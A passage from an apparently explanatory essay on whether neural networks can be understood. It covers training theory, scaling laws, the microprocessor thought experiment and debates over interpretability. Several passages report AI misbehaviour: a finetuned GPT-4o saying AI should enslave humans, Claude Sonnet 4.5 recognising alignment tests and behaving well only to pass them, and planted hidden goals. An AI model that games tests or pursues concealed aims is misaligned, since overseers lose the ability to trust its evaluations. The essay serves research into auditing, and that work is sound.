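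The same condition stops the network from learning features, the ability that makes deep learning useful. If the weights hardly move, the inner activations stay almost as they were when the weights were random, so no neuron learns to detect a curve or a dog's head. With a different starting scale, very wide networks do learn features, but their training is much harder to analyse, so the guarantee is strongest for networks that don't learn them.

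Theorists have also found regularities in how training proceeds. Suppose a network had a single weight and its loss were a parabola with curvature s. Each training step of size η would multiply the weight's distance from the bottom by (1 − ηs). If η is 0.1 and s is 15, that factor is −0.5, so the weight overshoots the bottom but gets closer each time. If s is 25, the factor is −1.5, and each overshoot is larger than the last. The overshoots grow whenever s is greater than 2/η, which is 20 here.

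When every training step uses all the data, the sharpest curvature in real networks typically rises until it reaches about 2/η, then hovers there instead of making the weights diverge. Simon and colleagues report that theorists can explain why the curvature stops rising and can closely model the path the weights take. They can't yet explain why it rises in realistic networks.

This is a precise, tested prediction about training, but the invented lender couldn't use it to work out which applicants its network will refuse. Simon and colleagues accept that limit. They call the theory they hope for "learning mechanics" and expect it to describe averages over many weights and examples, much as physicists describe the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. They would consider the theory successful if it greatly reduced trial and error, helped people design training data and gave safety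 research a firm basis.

Sceptics object that researchers have looked for such a theory for decades. Simon and colleagues answer that major sciences have usually taken that long, and that today's large networks give theorists much more to measure. Sceptics also object that the theory covers systems far more primitive than a language model. Simon and colleagues admit that extending it to language models will take considerable time, but parts of the theory are already useful. For example, engineers can tune the step size on a small network and use it on a large one, because theory shows how to scale the settings with the network's width.

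### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

The best-known predictions about large models are scaling laws, which researchers found by experiment. In simplified form, one of them is

loss ≈ a / Cᵅ

where C is the computing power used in training, and a and α are constants. If α is 0.05, ten times as much computing power lowers the loss by about 11%. Developers measure the constants on small models and extend the curve. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described predicting the model's final loss from models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. But nobody can yet reliably calculate α in advance from the data and the architecture, and Simon and colleagues list this among the field's open problems.

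A forecast of the loss is a poor guide to particular abilities, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and training raises the probability of the correct token in those cases from 1% to 99%. The average loss falls by only about 0.0005, which is too little to notice on a graph where the loss is around 2.

Predicting a specific ability by extending the trend in earlier models' performance can also fail. OpenAI's report gives the example of hindsight neglect, a task in which a model must judge whether a bet was sensible given what the person knew at the time, regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse at this, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Sharkey and colleagues write that interpretability researchers are still far from being able to predict when a model will learn a specific ability.

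Training can also change a model's behaviour in ways that its developers didn't intend. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful or hostile answers to these questions.

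The researchers hadn't expected this. They also trained a model on similar examples in which the user asked for the flawed code for a good reason, such as a computer security class, and that model did not become hostile. So the insecure code alone was not enough to cause the change. The change also seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions, which scaling laws don't measure.

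Developers can, however, expect similar training to give broadly similar results. Simon and colleagues describe experiments in which image generators with quite different architectures produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Developers can also forecast a model's average error well, but they are much worse at forecasting what a new model will be able to do and how it will behave, which matters more to the people who use it.

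### Could anyone ever understand one?

Whether anyone could ever understand a neural network depends on what counts as understanding. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied this question using a 1970s chip that engineers already understand completely. The chip ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. Jonas and Kording treated a simulation of the chip's 3,510 transistors as if it were a brain, and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

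In one experiment, researchers removed one transistor at a time from a chip that ran three games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Removing one of the others stopped some games but not all. No transistor is specialised for a game, and each does a small part of a general job, such as adding two digits. But a neuroscientist might conclude from these results that the chip contained transistors specifically for Donkey Kong, one of the games.

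Other methods were just as misleading. Some transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Summarising the activity of all the transistors at once recovered some real signals, such as the chip's clock, but these revealed little about how the chip processes information.

Jonas and Kording knew what a satisfying explanation of the chip would look like, because students learn it in computing courses. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out. Each module has a known job, and engineers know how to build the modules from simple circuits, and the circuits from transistors. None of the methods produced anything like this explanation, even though the researchers could record and change every part of the chip. This suggests that access to every weight in a network,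 or a label for every neuron, isn't enough to understand it.

Interpretability researchers have a partial reply. Jonas and Kording say that removing transistors might have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Researchers can do something close to this with a language model by giving it one sum and tracing how it gets the answer. They can also test a proposed mechanism by predicting what an intervention will do. These methods might work better on the chip than the ones Jonas and Kording tried, but someone would have to test them.

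The chip also differs from a neural network in that engineers designed it in modules, so there was a neat description for the methods to find. Nobody designed the inside of a neural network, and it may have no equally neat description, which makes the problem look harder. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, consider it just an assumption that AI contains processes humans can grasp.

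Kording returned to the question in 2019 with Timothy Lillicrap, and they pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but describing the trained network takes millions of weights. If understanding requires a compact description, people may understand how the network learns far better than what it has learned, and Lillicrap and Kording suspect that the same is true of brains. This is a good reason to study training, as Simon and colleagues do. But being able to describe the training briefly doesn't mean being able to predict the result. Betley and colleagues knew how their extra training worked, and it needed only 6,000 examples, but the result still surprised them.

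### The case against looking for mechanisms

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that an advanced model is probably too large to explain in terms a person could hold in mind. Its weights fill terabytes, while a person can hold about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be more than a billion times smaller than the model. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, engineers could probably have built something far smaller in the first place. The small network that adds supports their point, because its formula is short only because addition is simple, and nobody needs a neural network to add.

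A defender can reply that nobody needs the whole model explained in one paragraph. An applicant who is refused a loan wants to know why, and the answer may be short even if the network is enormous. But Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that short explanations leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. An explanation that covers 99% of a lender's decisions may omit the ones that a regulator most needs to see.

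Their other main argument, in the AI Frontiers article, is that the field has a poor record. In a 2021 study, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the same neuron responded to quite different sentences in another collection of text. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model involved in one task, but those parts did less well when the researchers slightly changed the task's format. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns on this research "roughly nonexistent".

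That was too harsh even in 2025, and it is harder to defend now that Anthropic has used a model's activations to track down why the model answered English questions in Russian. Still, the tool it used gave researchers a lead rather than a full mechanism, which fits the top-down alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer. Researchers would work as meteorologists do when they forecast weather without following molecules. They would find patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. Hendrycks and Hiscott would count it as success if people could set a safety goal and directly measure and improve how well a model meets it, even if nobody could explain the mechanism.

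The comparison with weather is imperfect because meteorologists know the physics of air and can check thousands of forecasts a day against what happened. Someone who strengthens a pattern labelled "honesty" in a model has no such theory, and may have no independent way to check whether the model has become more honest or only sounds more honest.

Even a difficulty that looks permanent might not be. *Media Monitor*, summarising a book extract in MIT Technology Review, reports that the physicist Mario Krenn expects computers to find solutions in physics that physicists can't understand, probably soon. Krenn calls this the "dystopia of future science", but thinks that tools, possibly including AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. Henry points out that biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what it does.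 He takes this as a sign that understanding is slow work, not that it is impossible.

### How much understanding is enough?

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, "or to accomplish other practical goals". These are very different standards. No one can predict what a large model will do on arbitrary inputs, but several groups have used partial knowledge for practical goals. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* favours the practical standard and proposes judging explanations partly by what people can do with them.

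Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that people's ignorance of how their own AI works is almost unprecedented in the history of technology. He wants an "MRI for AI", a test that would very probably detect a wide range of faults, such as a tendency to deceive or a weakness that lets users get round the model's safeguards. It would not need to describe every neuron. He bet strongly that researchers would have it within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035), but he worried that very powerful AI might arrive first.

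Amodei also said that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the researchers had found at most about 3% of the concepts.

Anthropic also set itself a nearer goal, that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". By late 2026, its tools had detected some problems, including an aim that researchers had planted in a model. But the tool that turns activations into text still produced many false claims, which suggests that detection was not yet reliable. It is also hard to establish whether the tools detect most problems, because nobody has a complete list of a model's problems.

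In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that "Alignment auditing is starting to get really hard", VandeHei and Allen report. He added that auditors would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability, to keep up. This supports Amodei's view that people need these tools, but it also suggests that the existing ones were not good enough a few months before 2027.

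Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind no longer aims for a complete account of how models work. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) uses work by Anthropic as its main example. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Researchers used just one pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern in its activations associated with being tested, then subtracted that pattern as the model ran. The rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%.

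The researchers understood very little of what was happening inside the model, but they had learned that the 0% was misleading. The 8% is less certain, because the subtraction only partly solved the problem, and Nanda's team notes that it is hard to tell whether such a change has removed the model's awareness of the test or had some other effect.

Nanda's team would accept success on a concrete task with a measurable result, if the task stands in for something that matters. Their suggestions include finding a model's hidden goal and preventing the kind of broad misbehaviour that Betley and colleagues found, without changing the training data. They warn that a task can be a poor substitute for the real problem. For example, a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" would do well on an easy test but miss a model that lies more carefully.

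The team changed course for several reasons. Sparse autoencoders still made large errors, with no sign that these would go away. Also, when researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts may take over its job and make it look unimportant. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda recommended combining many imperfect methods. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, summed up Nanda's view of the most ambitious version of the field as "probably dead". Nanda's team is more cautious in writing and doesn't rule out that it could work with more time.

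Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's study of sparse networks, defends the ambitious version of interpretability in *an ambitious vision for interpretability*. He argues that people who fix a model without knowing why the fix works can't tell when it will stop working, and that future models may be very different from today's. Two explanations can also fit everything a model does in tests. If one of them is that the model is secretly pursuing its own aims, people need to look at the mechanism to tell which is right.

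Gao sets a demanding standard for success. Researchers would have to replace a network's activations with ones predicted from their explanations without making the network perform worse. Circuits would have to be both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour they explain. He thinks researchers could meet this standard for GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018. On the strictest tests that he and his colleagues can devise, every existing method scores zero. Gao concludes that the field has a clear way to measure progress, but a sceptic could just as easily conclude that the goal is out of reach.

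One commenter on Gao's post doubts that even unlimited time would be enough. The commenter argues that answering a single question about a model with certainty would require knowing the whole network, because something elsewhere in it could invalidate the answer. The commenter also asks how Gao's approach would differ from the practical one if he accepted answers that were well supported but not certain.

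The commenter's argument applies most strongly to claims that something is absent. The invented lender could show that its network uses applicants' postcodes by switching off one pathway that carries them and seeing decisions change. To show that the network never uses postcodes, directly or through other facts, the lender would have to rule out every pathway, including those that affect only a few applicants.
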